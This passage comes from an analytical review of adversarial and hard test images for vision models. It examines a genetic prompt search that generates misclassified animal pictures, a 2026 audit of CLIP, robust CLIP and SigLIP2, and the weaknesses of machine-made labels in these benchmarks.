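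A child takes the word for each slot from one parent or the other at random. If one parent describes two green cats in fog and the other describes one white cat in humid weather, a child might describe two white cats in fog. Each word then has a 1% chance of mutating into another word from the same list. Finally, the algorithm draws the prompts that survive into the next generation, again in proportion to fitness.

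With 20 prompts of seven words each, a 1% mutation rate changes between one and two words per generation on average, so almost all the variety has to come from the random starting prompts. If the starting words are drawn evenly, there is a 7% chance, $(7/8)^{20}$, that a particular weather word is in none of the 20 prompts for an animal. The search will then probably never test that word properly.

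The algorithm also shrinks the word lists. In each generation, it takes the prompt with the lowest fitness, D in the example, and deletes two of its words at random from the lists. Zhu and colleagues report that this reduced the number of queries needed to pass a 70% success rate from 201 to 127, which saves money when a generator such as DALL·E 3 costs 12 cents per image. The drawback is that a useful word can be deleted because the other words in its prompt were ineffective. If "snowy" appears with six harmless words, the algorithm may delete it even though snow would have caused errors in another scene.

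### Results on ResNet-101

The main experiments used ten animals (cat, dog, spider, horse, chicken, butterfly, cow, sheep, elephant and squirrel) and ran for eight generations. They targeted two versions of ResNet-101, which has more layers than ResNet-50: one trained on ImageNet, and one trained further on Animals-10, a set of about 28,000 pictures of the same ten animals. The further training was added because ImageNet covers these animals very unevenly, with 118 subcategories of dog but only one of horse.

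Zhu and colleagues compared the search with three simpler ways of writing prompts: asking only for the animal, filling the slots at random, and combinatorial testing, which spreads the prompts over different combinations of words. The table gives the share of pictures that ResNet-101 got wrong, averaged over the ten animals.

| Source of the prompts | Trained on ImageNet | Trained further on Animals-10 |
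|---|---|---|
| Animal name only | 4.1% | 1.0% |
| Random words | 36.5% | 29.3% |
| Combinatorial testing | 37.6% | 31.5% |
| Genetic search | 84.7% | 85.7% |

For the ImageNet version, the classifier's error rate rose by about 81 percentage points from the plainest prompts to the final ones. Random words alone accounted for 32 of those points, so the classifier already made many more errors on odd scenes that nobody had optimised against it. The search added another 48 points.

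Error rates varied widely between animals. With random words, the ImageNet version misclassified 76.5% of the dogs but only 3.0% of the chickens. After further training, it misclassified 12.7% of the dogs and 46.8% of the chickens. Even with the plainest prompts, the ImageNet version had misclassified 29.2% of the dogs. Zhu and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's imbalance is the cause, but dogs have by far the most training images, so one would expect them to be easy. The search pushed the error rate for every animal to at least 69.7% in both versions.

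Some of the errors counted in the ImageNet version may also be reasonable answers, because ImageNet has a class for sunglasses. If the network could still give any of its 1,000 answers, "sunglasses" would be a reasonable label for a cat wearing a pair. The students removed photographs with two valid labels from ImageNet-A for a similar reason. The version trained on Animals-10 is a useful check because its classes are all animals, and the search made it misclassify images just as often.

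The comparison with random words is somewhat unfair because the algorithm tries about 160 prompts per animal over eight generations and ends with 20, whereas the random baseline tries only 20 and keeps them all. A better control would draw 160 random prompts and keep the 20 that caused the most errors. If one random prompt in eight fools the classifier about 85% of the time, keeping those would match the genetic search without crossover or mutation. The experiment shows that such prompts exist and that the search finds them, but not that evolving prompts works better than sampling many and keeping those that cause the most errors.

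### Which words survived

Zhu and colleagues next looked at 198 misclassified pictures from the most successful prompts, to see which words came up most.

| Slot | Most frequent words | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Number | two | 50.5% |
| Colour | green | 61.0% |
| Appearance | wearing clothes | 38.1% |
| Appearance | wearing a pair of glasses | 35.5% |
| Gesture | stretching | 53.3% |
| Weather | foggy | 46.3% |
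| Weather | humid | 35.5% |

Fog and humidity make up 82% of the weather, although they are only two of the eight words on the list. A set of images made this way therefore contains a lot of fog and very little snow or sun.

High frequency doesn't prove that a word causes errors. In a genetic algorithm, a useless word can spread because it first appeared in the same prompt as a useful one, and random deletions can remove its competitors. If "green" causes errors and the first successful prompt with "green" also contained "two", both words will become common.

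Zhu and colleagues tested the words in 12 new prompts, such as one asking for a dog wearing clothes on a foggy day, and used Midjourney to generate 48 pictures. ResNet-101 misclassified 35 of them (72.9%), compared with 29.3% for random words. This is good evidence that the words as a group make pictures harder to classify, but it doesn't isolate the effect of each word, because the example prompt combines clothes with fog. Testing one word at a time in otherwise plain prompts would show which ones matter.

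A word in a prompt also differs from the condition it names. Humidity isn't directly visible in a picture, so ResNet-101 reacted to whatever Midjourney draws when a prompt contains "humid", perhaps haze or wet fur. Another generator may draw something else. The most frequent word was "green", and real photos won't show a green dog or horse unless the animal has been painted.

### Transfer to other generators and classifiers

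If the prompts expose real weaknesses in the classifier, they should cause errors whichever image generator is used. To test this, Zhu and colleagues took 50 prompts from a search with Midjourney and 50 from a search with Stable Diffusion, an open model. They used each of seven generators to make 200 images from each set. The table shows how many of these images ResNet-101 misclassified.

| Generator that drew the pictures | Prompts found with Midjourney | Prompts found with Stable Diffusion |
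|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 93% | 57% |
| Stable Diffusion | 73% | 73% |
| DALL·E 2 | 78% | 58% |
| DALL·E 3 | 63% | 53% |
| Mysterious XL v4 | 80% | 60% |
| Dreamshaper XL alpha 2 | 90% | 80% |
| Real Cartoon XL v4 | 80% | 80% |

All these rates are high, but the table has no column for plain or random prompts, so we can't tell how much of each rate is due to the wording. The prompts found with Stable Diffusion caused more errors on images from Dreamshaper and Real Cartoon than on Stable Diffusion's own, so those two generators may be adding difficulty of their own. Real Cartoon, judging by its name, could well draw animals in a style that is hard for a network trained on photographs to classify, whatever weather the prompt describes.

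Transfer between classifiers was even stronger. Zhu and colleagues ran the search against each of three classifiers, collected 100 images from each run, and tested 12 classifiers on the images. ViT is an ordinary transformer, and they describe ConvNeXt-L as adversarially trained.

| Classifier targeted by the search | Its own errors | Errors of the other eleven |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 97% | 86% to 92% |
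| ViT | 95% | 84% to 99% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 77% | 72% to 88% |

As on ImageNet-A, adversarial training gave little protection. On the images found against ResNet, the two adversarially trained models, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, had error rates of 91% and 88%.

In the last row, nine of the other eleven classifiers made more errors than ConvNeXt-L, even though the images were chosen specifically to fool ConvNeXt-L. The errors evidently don't come from quirks of one network. Zhu and colleagues take the transfer as a sign that the method doesn't depend on a classifier's architecture. The errors could also transfer because the images are badly drawn. If a picture labelled "cat" doesn't show a recognisable cat, every competent classifier will get it "wrong".

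The same words also caused errors in a task the search had not involved. Zhu and colleagues put them into 30 prompts about people and tested a classifier that sorts faces into seven racial groups. The classifier disagreed with the prompt on 53.3% of 120 pictures, compared with 25.0% when the prompts used random words. A search run directly against this classifier reached 89%. These results are harder to interpret than those for animals because the "correct" group is the one named in the prompt. A viewer can check whether a picture shows a horse, but a disagreement about race could come from how the generator draws people of that group as easily as from the classifier.

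### The check on real photographs

To test whether the words also matter in real photographs, Zhu and colleagues searched Google for phrases such as "A cat is stretching" and "A horse in a foggy day". They collected 50 images with these phrases and another 50 using random words from the lists. ResNet-101 misclassified 42% of the first group and 14% of the second.

With samples of 50, the 95% interval is about 29% to 56% for the searched words and 7% to 26% for the random ones. The interval for the 28-point gap is roughly 11 to 45 points, so the difference is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

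This is the most important result in the paper for anyone who wants to use generated images as a test, because it shows that the descriptions found by the search also raise errors on real photographs. It also suggests that generated images exaggerate the problem. ResNet-101 misclassified 42% of the real photographs and 72.9% of the generated images with similar words, compared with 14% and about 30% for random words. Part of the gap could come from the prompts, which can combine several odd features, whereas a photo search for a horse in fog specifies only one. The rest could come from how the generator draws.

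The result also pools several conditions. The total of 21 errors doesn't show whether, for example, fog caused most of them and stretching hardly any, and 50 photographs are too few to split by condition and find out. Using image search also biases the sample. Searches for a horse in fog tend to return dramatic silhouettes, because photographers publish those, while a farm's security camera on a misty morning would record duller and possibly easier images.

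### The label is whatever the prompt named

The method's main weakness is that nobody looks at an image before it gets its label. The label is the animal named in the prompt, even if the generator drew it badly or left it out. Photographs in ImageNet-A could also have wrong labels, but a student had looked at each one.

The search makes this worse because a word can raise a prompt's fitness by making either the classifier or the generator fail, and the attack success rate counts both in the same way. Several of the surviving words could plausibly do either. Fog hides the animal, clothes cover its body, and stretching puts it in a pose that generators may draw badly. When the search ran without the similarity term, the classifier was wrong more than 70% of the time on pictures that volunteers rated 3.3 on average, meaning they could barely see the intended animal.

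How much could bad pictures distort the main result? Let $v$ be the share of valid pictures, meaning those that clearly show the named animal, and let $e$ be the classifier's error rate on them. In the worst case, the classifier counts as wrong on every invalid picture. Then

$$\text{ASR} = v\,e + (1-v), \qquad\text{so}\qquad e = \frac{\text{ASR}-(1-v)}{v}.$$

If 90% of the pictures were valid, an attack success rate of 84.7% would mean the classifier's true error rate was 83%. If only half were valid, the true error rate would still be 69%. About three-quarters of the pictures would have to be invalid for it to be as low as 36.5%, the rate that random words caused. Invalid pictures are therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

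Invalid pictures lower the score a perfect classifier can get, as label errors do in ImageNet-A. If 20% of a test set is invalid, a perfect classifier will score about 80%.

The average rating of 8.1 with the similarity term is reassuring, but it doesn't measure how many pictures are valid. If 40 of the 50 pictures were rated 9.5 and the other ten 2.5, the average would also be 8.1, and a fifth of the set would be useless. Zhu and colleagues report a spread of 0.6 around the average, which would rule out such a mixture only if it is the spread between pictures rather than between volunteers. Asking the volunteers to name the animal, without telling them the answer, would have shown which pictures were valid.

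The judge, CLIP, is also an image classifier, and the similarity term favours pictures that CLIP recognises. If that term affects the search as much as the ratings suggest, CLIP has an advantage over other models in later tests on the same pictures.

Software testers ran into this difficulty before text-to-image models became common. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an input valid if a person can confidently give it one of the labels in the task. This definition is looser than the one above, since a clear picture of a dog is valid for an animal classifier even if the test expects "cat", so they checked separately whether the expected label was still right. With 220 human assessors, they studied five older tools that alter existing images or use simpler generative models. Automatic checkers accepted 84% of the generated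 images, but the images didn't always keep their expected labels.

The automatic checkers agreed with people 78% of the time and had more trouble with visually rich images. They work differently from CLIP, so the figure doesn't carry over to the similarity term, but it is a reason not to leave the check to a machine. Most of the older tools also had an advantage that Zhu and colleagues lack, because they started with an image whose label was known and changed it slightly, whereas a text-to-image model generates an image from the sentence alone.

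Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, faced the same issue a year before Zhu and colleagues, with a similar method called PromptAttack. They also filled a template with words, had a generator draw the scenes and looked for descriptions that caused errors. In their account, a generator can draw the right object in the wrong condition, the wrong object, or something that looks like no real image at all. They define a systematic error by the excess

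$$R(z) = R_f(z) - R_B(z),$$

where $R_f(z)$ is the classifier's average loss on images of the condition $z$ and $R_B(z)$ is the loss that remains even for an ideal observer. Fog so thick that nobody could see the cow would raise both terms and leave the difference small. They couldn't measure $R_B$, so they chose classes and conditions for which it should be close to zero.

They also replaced the average over a prompt's pictures with the median. Suppose a classifier has a loss of 0.1 on each of five well-drawn pictures and 0.95 on each of three that don't show the object. The mean loss is 0.42, which looks like a serious weakness, but the median is 0.1. The fitness used by Zhu and colleagues would count the three bad pictures as three errors in eight. The median fails once more than half of a prompt's pictures are bad, and it also hides real weaknesses that affect fewer than half.

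### Two generators with better label checks

In *LANCE*, Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023) avoided some of these problems by starting from real photographs. They took 50 validation images from each of 15 ImageNet classes and had one model caption each image. A language model then changed one aspect of the caption, such as the background or an adjective, and Stable Diffusion edited the photograph to match while leaving the rest alone. In one example, replacing the huskies in front of a dog sled with schnauzers made ResNet-50 miss the sled.

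Every edited picture can be compared directly with its original, which is not possible with RTA-100 or the search by Zhu and colleagues. Prabhu and colleagues also ran a control that Zhu and colleagues did not run. When they passed the photographs through the generator without editing them, ResNet-50's accuracy stayed at 79.86%. With the edits, it fell to 74.01%.

That is a loss of about 6 points, compared with 81 points in the search by Zhu and colleagues. The two experiments measure different things, since LANCE changes one aspect of an ordinary photograph and doesn't search for the worst combination. Part of the 6-point loss may also come from edits that made the original label wrong. Fifteen people checked 50 of the edited pictures and judged the original label still plausible for 95% of them. In one failure that Prabhu and colleagues describe, a typewriter became a stapler in a picture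 labelled "space bar". If 5% of the edited pictures no longer show their class, that alone would lower ResNet-50's accuracy by up to 4 points, which is most of the loss. Only 50 pictures were checked, so the true share of such pictures could be much smaller or somewhat larger.

In *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) returned to filtering, but with generated pictures instead of downloaded ones. They used Stable Diffusion to generate pictures, such as a backpack in a wheat field, by combining 113 kinds of object with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials. CLIP classified between 94% and 96% of these correctly. The researchers then kept only the pictures that four models, three of them versions of CLIP, all misclassified.

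As with the mislabelled dragonflies, such a filter also keeps pictures that don't show the named object. Zhang and colleagues therefore had graduate students, and then 679 crowd workers, check the surviving pictures. The workers agreed 91% of the time. The standard was lenient, because workers could accept an object that would only serve the same purpose as the named one. The final set has 4,835 pictures.

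On these pictures ResNet-101 scored 12.64%, down from 67.66% on ImageNet, and a smaller CLIP model that wasn't used in the filtering scored 21.9%. So generated images can be very hard for classifiers even after people have checked the labels, which supports Zhu and colleagues' general claim. The large vision-language models in the same experiment only had to choose between the right answer and one wrong one, so their scores aren't directly comparable. MiniGPT-4 scored about 72%, and LLaVA scored 49.65%, which is no better than guessing.

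Zhang and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 further on generated pictures that the filter models had classified correctly. Its accuracy rose from 8.6% to 27.9% on ImageNet-D and from 21.5% to 26.1% on ObjectNet's real household photographs. Extra training on ordinary ImageNet pictures instead raised ObjectNet accuracy to 24.8%. The much smaller gain on photographs suggests that the network had mostly learned what Stable Diffusion's pictures look like, and only partly how to recognise objects in strange places.

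## The 2026 audit that tested the three kinds of image together

Hendrycks and colleagues, Azuma and Matsui, and Zhu and colleagues tested different models, so their papers don't show how one model handles all three kinds of image. In April 2026, Jia and colleagues published an audit that tested the same models on all three. They report that CLIP did badly on the generated animals, that versions of CLIP hardened against pixel attacks did worse than ordinary CLIP, and that the newer SigLIP2 family did best. These rankings are plausible, but the experiments often don't fully support the explanations given for them.

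### Models and tasks

Jia and colleagues tested 22 vision-language models, which handle both images and text. Ten are versions of CLIP: three from OpenAI, one with a ResNet as its image encoder, and six that other researchers had trained further to resist pixel perturbations. Four are SigLIP2 models from Google DeepMind, which were trained on captioned images much as CLIP was. The other eight (four PaliGemma2 and four BLIP2 models) attach a language model to an image encoder so they can answer in words.

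The audit includes three tasks. In zero-shot classification, each class name follows the phrase "a photo of a". In segmentation, the model marks the pixels that belong to a named object, and in visual question answering, it answers a question about the picture. Jia and colleagues left BLIP2 out of the classification test and describe using PaliGemma2 only for question answering, so the classification test covered 14 of the 22 models.

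### How LangAdv was made

For LangAdv, Jia and colleagues reran the genetic search of Zhu and colleagues with the same ten animals, 20 prompts per animal and eight generations, but replaced Midjourney with Z-Image, an open-source generator. The search produced 160 images per animal and an attack success rate above 84%. They used 100 images of each animal in the tests, or 1,000 in total.

The audit doesn't name the classifier that the search tried to fool. If it was a CLIP model, CLIP's low score on LangAdv would partly result from how the images were selected, like ResNet-50's score of zero on ImageNet-A. If it was a ResNet, as in the original experiment, the low score would be evidence that the images transfer between models.

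They also don't explain how they chose 100 images out of 160. With a success rate of 84%, the target classifier would misclassify about 134 of the 160, enough to fill the final set. The target would score 0% if they chose only from those 134, compared with about 16% if they picked at random from all 160.

They also don't report which words survived the search. Their example prompt, about two green dogs wearing clothes and stretching in fog, combines the words that Zhu and colleagues found most often. LangAdv probably contains many foggy images too, but we can't tell how many without the word counts.

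One passage in the audit describes LangAdv as images selected from Animals-10, with misleading "textual elements" embedded in them. Animals-10 is a collection of photographs, so this conflicts with the researchers' account of generating the images. They probably took only the class names from Animals-10, and the "textual elements" are probably the words in the prompts.

### The three sets side by side

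| | ImageNet-A | RTA-100 | LangAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the images | Photographs found online | Photographs staged by Azuma and Matsui | Pictures generated by Z-Image |
| Selection | Two ResNet-50s, then graduate students | No filtering by errors; wrong labels attached to objects | Genetic search over prompts, then 100 per animal by an unstated rule |
| Target model | ResNet-50 | None | Unnamed classifier |
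| Images | 7,500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Classes | 200 | 100 | 10 |
| Human checking | Students examined every photograph kept | The makers knew each object and its wrong label | None reported |

Only ImageNet-A consists of photographs that people took for reasons unrelated to testing classifiers. RTA-100 shows real objects in scenes that were each arranged to include a wrong label. LangAdv contains no photographs. Jia and colleagues call all three kinds of image "natural", although they acknowledge that their benchmarks "do not exhaust the full space of real-world adversarial conditions".

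The sets also differ in what an error means. An error on RTA-100 usually means the model read the label. An error on ImageNet-A could come from clutter, a small object or an odd pose, and one on LangAdv could come from a badly drawn animal.

### Three stated scores

In the text, Jia and colleagues give exact classification scores for only three combinations of model and test set. CLIP scored 38.25% on LangAdv, and robust CLIP scored 34.17% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on RTA-100.

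The 38.25% score must be an average, because a single model would need 382.5 correct answers on 1,000 images to reach it. Averaging four models' scores could produce this figure, but averaging three could not, so it probably combines the three OpenAI models with the ResNet version. The individual models' scores may differ widely.

The scores aren't comparable across sets either, because guessing would score 10% on LangAdv if the model chose among the ten animals, 1% on RTA-100 and 0.5% on ImageNet-A. CLIP's 38.25% is therefore worse than it looks beside robust CLIP's 34.17%.

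LangAdv also lacks a comparable baseline. Jia and colleagues use ordinary ImageNet photographs as their clean test, but LangAdv consists of generated images and covers different classes. Z-Image pictures of the same ten animals, generated without the searched words, would show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from those words. Zhu and colleagues ran this control with Midjourney, and their classifier got only 4.1% of the plain pictures wrong.

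The 1,000 images are also less informative than 1,000 independent ones. If the 100 pictures of each animal came evenly from 20 prompts, there would be five per prompt, and a model that fails on one is likely to fail on the others. With $m$ pictures per prompt and a correlation $\rho$ between their results, the variance of the score grows by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

For $m=5$ and a hypothetical correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, and LangAdv would be about as informative as 333 independent pictures. The standard error of a 38% score would be 2.7 percentage points instead of 1.5. Prompts that descend from the same parents also share words, which would increase the standard error further.

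### Is the failure on LangAdv about language?

Across the three tasks, Jia and colleagues found the largest drops on LangAdv. They conclude that CLIP's matching of images with text is vulnerable to "subtle linguistic variation".

In the classification test, however, only Z-Image receives the sentence about green dogs in fog. CLIP receives the picture Z-Image makes from it and a fixed list of phrases such as "a photo of a dog". The phrases are the same for every picture, so differences in wording can't explain why CLIP gets one picture right and another wrong.

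The pictures found by Zhu and colleagues also fooled ordinary image classifiers, which have no text encoder and have never seen a caption.

A test for linguistic fragility would keep the picture fixed and reword the class phrases. Radford and colleagues did something similar when they varied the phrasing on ImageNet. Jia and colleagues also cite Tran and Rossetto, who reworded texts and found CLIP's text encoder brittle. That is the right kind of evidence for linguistic fragility, but it doesn't come from LangAdv.

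A weaker version of their explanation could still be true. CLIP's image encoder might represent a green dog in a jacket well but place it far from the text vector for "dog". Training a linear classifier on the image vectors could test this. If the classifier recovered the right animal from pictures that zero-shot classification gets wrong, the fault would lie in the match between image and text, and otherwise in the image encoder or the pictures.

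### No human accuracy for LangAdv

Jia and colleagues report no human accuracy for LangAdv, so the pictures may be at fault. The human accuracy they cite, about 90%, is an old estimate for ImageNet-A. The ten volunteers in the 2024 study rated Midjourney pictures, so their ratings are weak evidence of how well Z-Image draws, for example, a stretching horse.

This makes CLIP's score hard to interpret. If only half the pictures clearly showed the named animal, and CLIP was marked wrong on all the others, its accuracy on the clear pictures would be 76.5%. If 90% of them did, it would be 42.5%.

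A high-scoring model would help by showing that at least the share of pictures it classifies correctly is recognisable. SigLIP2 did better than CLIP on LangAdv, so CLIP's 38.25% is probably not the ceiling. Jia and colleagues don't give SigLIP2's exact score in the text.

### Robust CLIP

"Robust CLIP" is a CLIP model whose image encoder was trained further to resist pixel perturbations. The paper *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compares the two methods used to train the six versions in the audit. Both methods start with the already trained CLIP encoder and train it for two more passes through ImageNet, which takes about 0.2% of the computation used in the original training.

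The older method, TeCoA, is ordinary adversarial training on the ImageNet labels, with the loss computed from CLIP's class probabilities. Schlarmann and colleagues argue that this damages CLIP's performance outside ImageNet, because the training uses only the names of ImageNet's classes. It can change the encoder's vectors in ways that suit those names but ruin comparisons with others, such as the names of car models. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) also treats this as overfitting and proposes training with richer descriptions instead.

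Their own method, FARE, uses no labels or text. Let $\phi_0$ be the original image encoder, $\phi$ the one in training, $x$ a photograph, $z$ a perturbed copy and $\varepsilon$ the largest change allowed to any pixel value. The loss for one photograph is

$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} \lVert \phi(z)-\phi_0(x)\rVert_2^2.$$

The new encoder thus learns to give a perturbed photograph the vector that the old encoder gave the clean one. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that if a picture's new and old vectors are close, its similarity to any text changes little. But training brings the vectors together only on ImageNet photographs, so they may not be close on a picture unlike those, such as a stingray on a beach.

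The table gives their results for the ViT-L/14 encoder. ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions of objects, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings. Both also count towards the average of 13 datasets.

| Encoder and training bound | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | 13 datasets | ImageNet, attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 87.9% | 59.6% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
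| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2% | 80.1% | 58.4% | 60.0% | 37.3% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2% | 85.5% | 59.7% | 67.0% | 16.6% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2% | 74.3% | 54.2% | 54.2% | 44.3% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4% | 80.2% | 56.7% | 61.1% | 33.3% |

The benefit against pixel attacks is large. Schlarmann and colleagues also attacked LLaVA, a system that answers questions about pictures, and tried to make it print chosen sentences such as "Sell your stocks". All 150 attempts at 4/255 succeeded with the original CLIP encoder, and none succeeded with an encoder trained at 4/255 by either method.

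However, the robust encoders lose accuracy on unattacked images. Most of this loss doesn't show up on ImageNet, because the encoders were trained on its photographs. At 2/255, TeCoA's accuracy on ImageNet even rises, while its average on the other datasets falls by 13 points.

### Does training against pixel perturbations make natural robustness worse?

Earlier work had already shown part of the weakness in robust CLIP that Jia and colleagues call a "previously unknown and serious risk". In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues found that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 did slightly worse than an ordinary one on ImageNet-A. The table by Schlarmann and colleagues also shows losses in accuracy on renditions and sketches.

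The audit adds evidence of a much bigger loss on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet-R. Jia and colleagues don't state ordinary CLIP's ImageNet-A score in the text, but *VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025) reports 70.8% for the original ViT-L/14, close to the 71.28% that Taesiri and colleagues measured. Robust CLIP scores 34.17%, about 37 points lower. The largest ImageNet-R loss in the table is under 14 points.

The difference may come partly from encoder size, since Jia and colleagues don't say which sizes went into their average of robust models, and smaller encoders do much worse on ImageNet-A. ImageNet-A may also magnify losses. Taori and colleagues found that it magnifies differences among ImageNet-trained networks that are more accurate than ResNet-50. CLIP doesn't follow the same trend, so this is only a hint, but a modest general loss could look large on a set built from another model's errors.

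TeCoA trains CLIP on ImageNet labels, which could teach it the same shortcuts that other ImageNet classifiers learn. ImageNet-A was built to expose those shortcuts, so the model's score on it could fall even without perturbations in training. A version trained on the same photographs and labels without attacks would separate the two causes, but Jia and colleagues report no such control.

This objection doesn't apply to FARE. The original encoder has a FARE loss of zero when $\varepsilon$ is zero, so any change must come from the perturbations. The average over 13 datasets falls from 73.1% to 67.0% at 2/255 and to 61.1% at 4/255, so stronger perturbations do more damage. This is good evidence that the training causes at least some of the drop.

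*Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) reports similar results from an independent comparison of CLIP with six adversarially fine-tuned versions. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the original scored 59.72%, and the fine-tuned models scored between 27.76% and 48.79%. On a dataset of flowers, accuracy fell from 65.43% to between 27.78% and 48.04%. The fine-tuned models trained on Tiny ImageNet, a small, low-resolution version of ImageNet, which probably made the drops in accuracy larger. They also gained little robustness, since none classified more than 3.71% of the ImageNet photographs correctly under attack.

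Those are standard photographs, so the results show a general drawback of adversarial fine-tuning, not a special weakness on natural adversarial examples. No one has yet independently confirmed the audit's result for robust CLIP on ImageNet-A.

Resistance to pixel attacks doesn't always lower accuracy on unattacked pictures. *R-TPT* (2025) describes a defence that leaves CLIP's weights alone and adjusts the text prompt for each incoming picture. The defence raised accuracy on attacked ImageNet photographs from 0.1% to 47.7%. On eight datasets of closely related classes, accuracy on clean pictures rose from 53.2% to 53.7%. On clean pictures from shifted versions of ImageNet, the method was about as accurate as the same kind of prompt adjustment without the defence.

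Other defences of this kind are less successful. The one proposed in *Diversifying Counterattacks*, which also works at test time, lowered accuracy by 17.81 points on clean ImageNet photographs but by less than one point on flowers. The loss in accuracy depends on the method and the pictures, so users who need protection from pixel attacks should measure it on the kind of images they plan to use.

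### Robust CLIP on written labels

Robust CLIP's average of 31.6% on RTA-100 is similar to the scores of some undefended CLIP models. *SCAM* (2025) reports RTA-100 scores between 30.4% and 35.4% for the five OpenAI models with ResNet encoders. The comparison is only rough because these figures may come from a different choice of candidate labels.

Training data made a large difference. Eleven models with the same ViT-B/16 architecture scored from 61.9% to 90.0%, even though all of them got at least 97% right on the paper's own photographs without misleading words. Six of them were trained on data from the same pool of web images and differed only in how that data was filtered. The model trained on the unfiltered pool scored 87.2%, and the one trained on image-text pairs that CLIP had rated as good matches scored 71.5%.

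One possible reason is that CLIP gives a high matching score to a picture that contains the words of its caption. A filter based on CLIP would keep many of these pictures, and a model trained on them would learn to rely on text. If so, choosing different training data could protect a model from misleading written labels in pictures without a special defence.

### SigLIP2's lead

Jia and colleagues found that SigLIP2 did best in nearly every classification test and was the most robust overall. They suggest that it benefited from more diverse training data or from deliberate training on difficult pictures.

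Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), in *SigLIP 2*, describe how they trained the models. The data came from a collection of 10 billion images, compared with CLIP's 400 million. CLIP's training compares each image with all the captions in a batch at once, whereas SigLIP2 treats every pairing of image $i$ and text $j$ as a separate yes-or-no question. The loss for one pairing is

$$L_{ij} = \log\big(1+\exp(-s_{ij}(t\cos(x_i,w_j)+b))\big),$$

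where $x_i$ and $w_j$ are the image and text vectors, $s_{ij}$ is 1 for a true pair and −1 for a false one, and $t$ and $b$ are a learned scale and bias. Jia and colleagues used this scale and bias when they tested SigLIP2. That can't have affected its accuracy, because applying the same positive scale and bias to every class leaves the order of the classes unchanged.

Tschannen and colleagues also trained the encoder to help write captions and to predict hidden parts of a picture. They selected training examples by how much the model could learn from them, but they describe doing this only for the smallest models, ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, so choosing difficult pictures can't explain the lead of the larger ones.

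Independent measurements show how much the lead depends on size. The CLIP and So400m rows below come from *VITRIX-CLIPIN*, and the others from *Perception Encoder* (2025). SigLIP is the older version of SigLIP2.

| Model | Image width in pixels | ImageNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP B/16 | 224 | 76.2% | 45.1% |
| SigLIP2 B/16 | 224 | 78.2% | 55.0% |
| CLIP L/14 | 224 | 75.5% | 70.8% |
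| CLIP L/14 | 336 | 76.6% | 77.5% |
| SigLIP L/16 | 384 | 82.1% | 76.5% |
| SigLIP2 L/16 | 384 | 83.1% | 84.3% |
| SigLIP2 So400m/16 | 384 | 84.1% | 83.2% |
| SigLIP2 g | 384 | 85.0% | 90.5% |

The smallest SigLIP2 model in the table beats CLIP L/14 on ImageNet but trails it by almost 16 points on ImageNet-A. A family average could therefore change a lot depending on which four models it includes. At similar size and resolution, SigLIP2 L/16 leads CLIP L/14 by about 7 points on ImageNet-A and by a similar margin on ImageNet.

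The comparison with the older SigLIP is better controlled because the size, resolution and amount of data match. The new training recipe added 8 to 10 points on ImageNet-A and one or two on ImageNet. Increasing CLIP's input resolution from 224 to 336 pixels added nearly 7 points on ImageNet-A and about one on ImageNet, as one would expect given that ImageNet-A contains so many small objects.

The best models have reached the estimated human accuracy of 90% on ImageNet-A. The largest model in *Perception Encoder* scored 92.6%, about 2 points above the largest SigLIP2. Doubtful labels could explain most of that gap.

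### Machine-made answers in the other two tasks

For segmentation, Jia and colleagues needed outlines of the objects in ImageNet-A and LangAdv. They produced them with Grounded-Segment-Anything, a tool that finds a named object and marks its pixels, and they report no human check of the results. The main score is the intersection over union,

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|P\cap T|}{|P\cup T|},$$

where $P$ is the set of pixels the model marks and $T$ is the set in the reference outline. Suppose a dressed dog covers 1,000 pixels, but the tool leaves out the 400 covered by its jacket. A model that marks the whole dog would score only 0.6. These pictures are in the test because they confuse vision models, so they are also the ones on which an automatic outline is least trustworthy.

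Jia and colleagues list pixel accuracy as a second measure but mention precision instead in their results. Pixel accuracy would be a poor measure on ImageNet-A because many objects there span a quarter of the picture's width and height or less, which is at most roughly a sixteenth of its area. On such an image, a model that marked nothing would still label about 94% or more of the pixels correctly.

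They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write the questions and answers about ImageNet-A and LangAdv, and again report no human check. If GPT-4o misidentifies an animal, a model that identifies it correctly loses a point, and a model that makes the same mistake gains one.

The models also used different components for these tasks. For segmentation, CLIP used an existing decoder called CLIPSeg, while SigLIP2 and BLIP2 used other decoders. For question answering, CLIP's encoder fed an older answering network, while PaliGemma2, which includes the language model Gemma2, represented SigLIP2. A better language model could give better answers from the same image features. Jia and colleagues also describe PaliGemma2's image encoder as SigLIP-So400m, a name from the original SigLIP family, so the question-answering test may not have used SigLIP2.

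BLIP2 has a similar problem, because one of its four versions was given example questions and answers before the test and the others were not. SigLIP2's lead in classification is therefore better evidence about image encoders than its lead in the other two tasks.

### Switching off attention heads

Jia and colleagues also looked for the parts of CLIP that cause the errors by switching off one attention head at a time and measuring how accuracy changed on each test set. Certain heads reacted strongly to the words in pictures with misleading text, but the researchers found no consistent pattern on ImageNet-A and LangAdv.

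The audit marks heads as critical if switching them off changes accuracy by more than 15%, but a word is missing from the description, so the direction of the change isn't clear. A rise and a fall call for opposite treatment, because the head was probably passing on the misleading word if accuracy rises, but CLIP needed it to recognise the object if accuracy falls.

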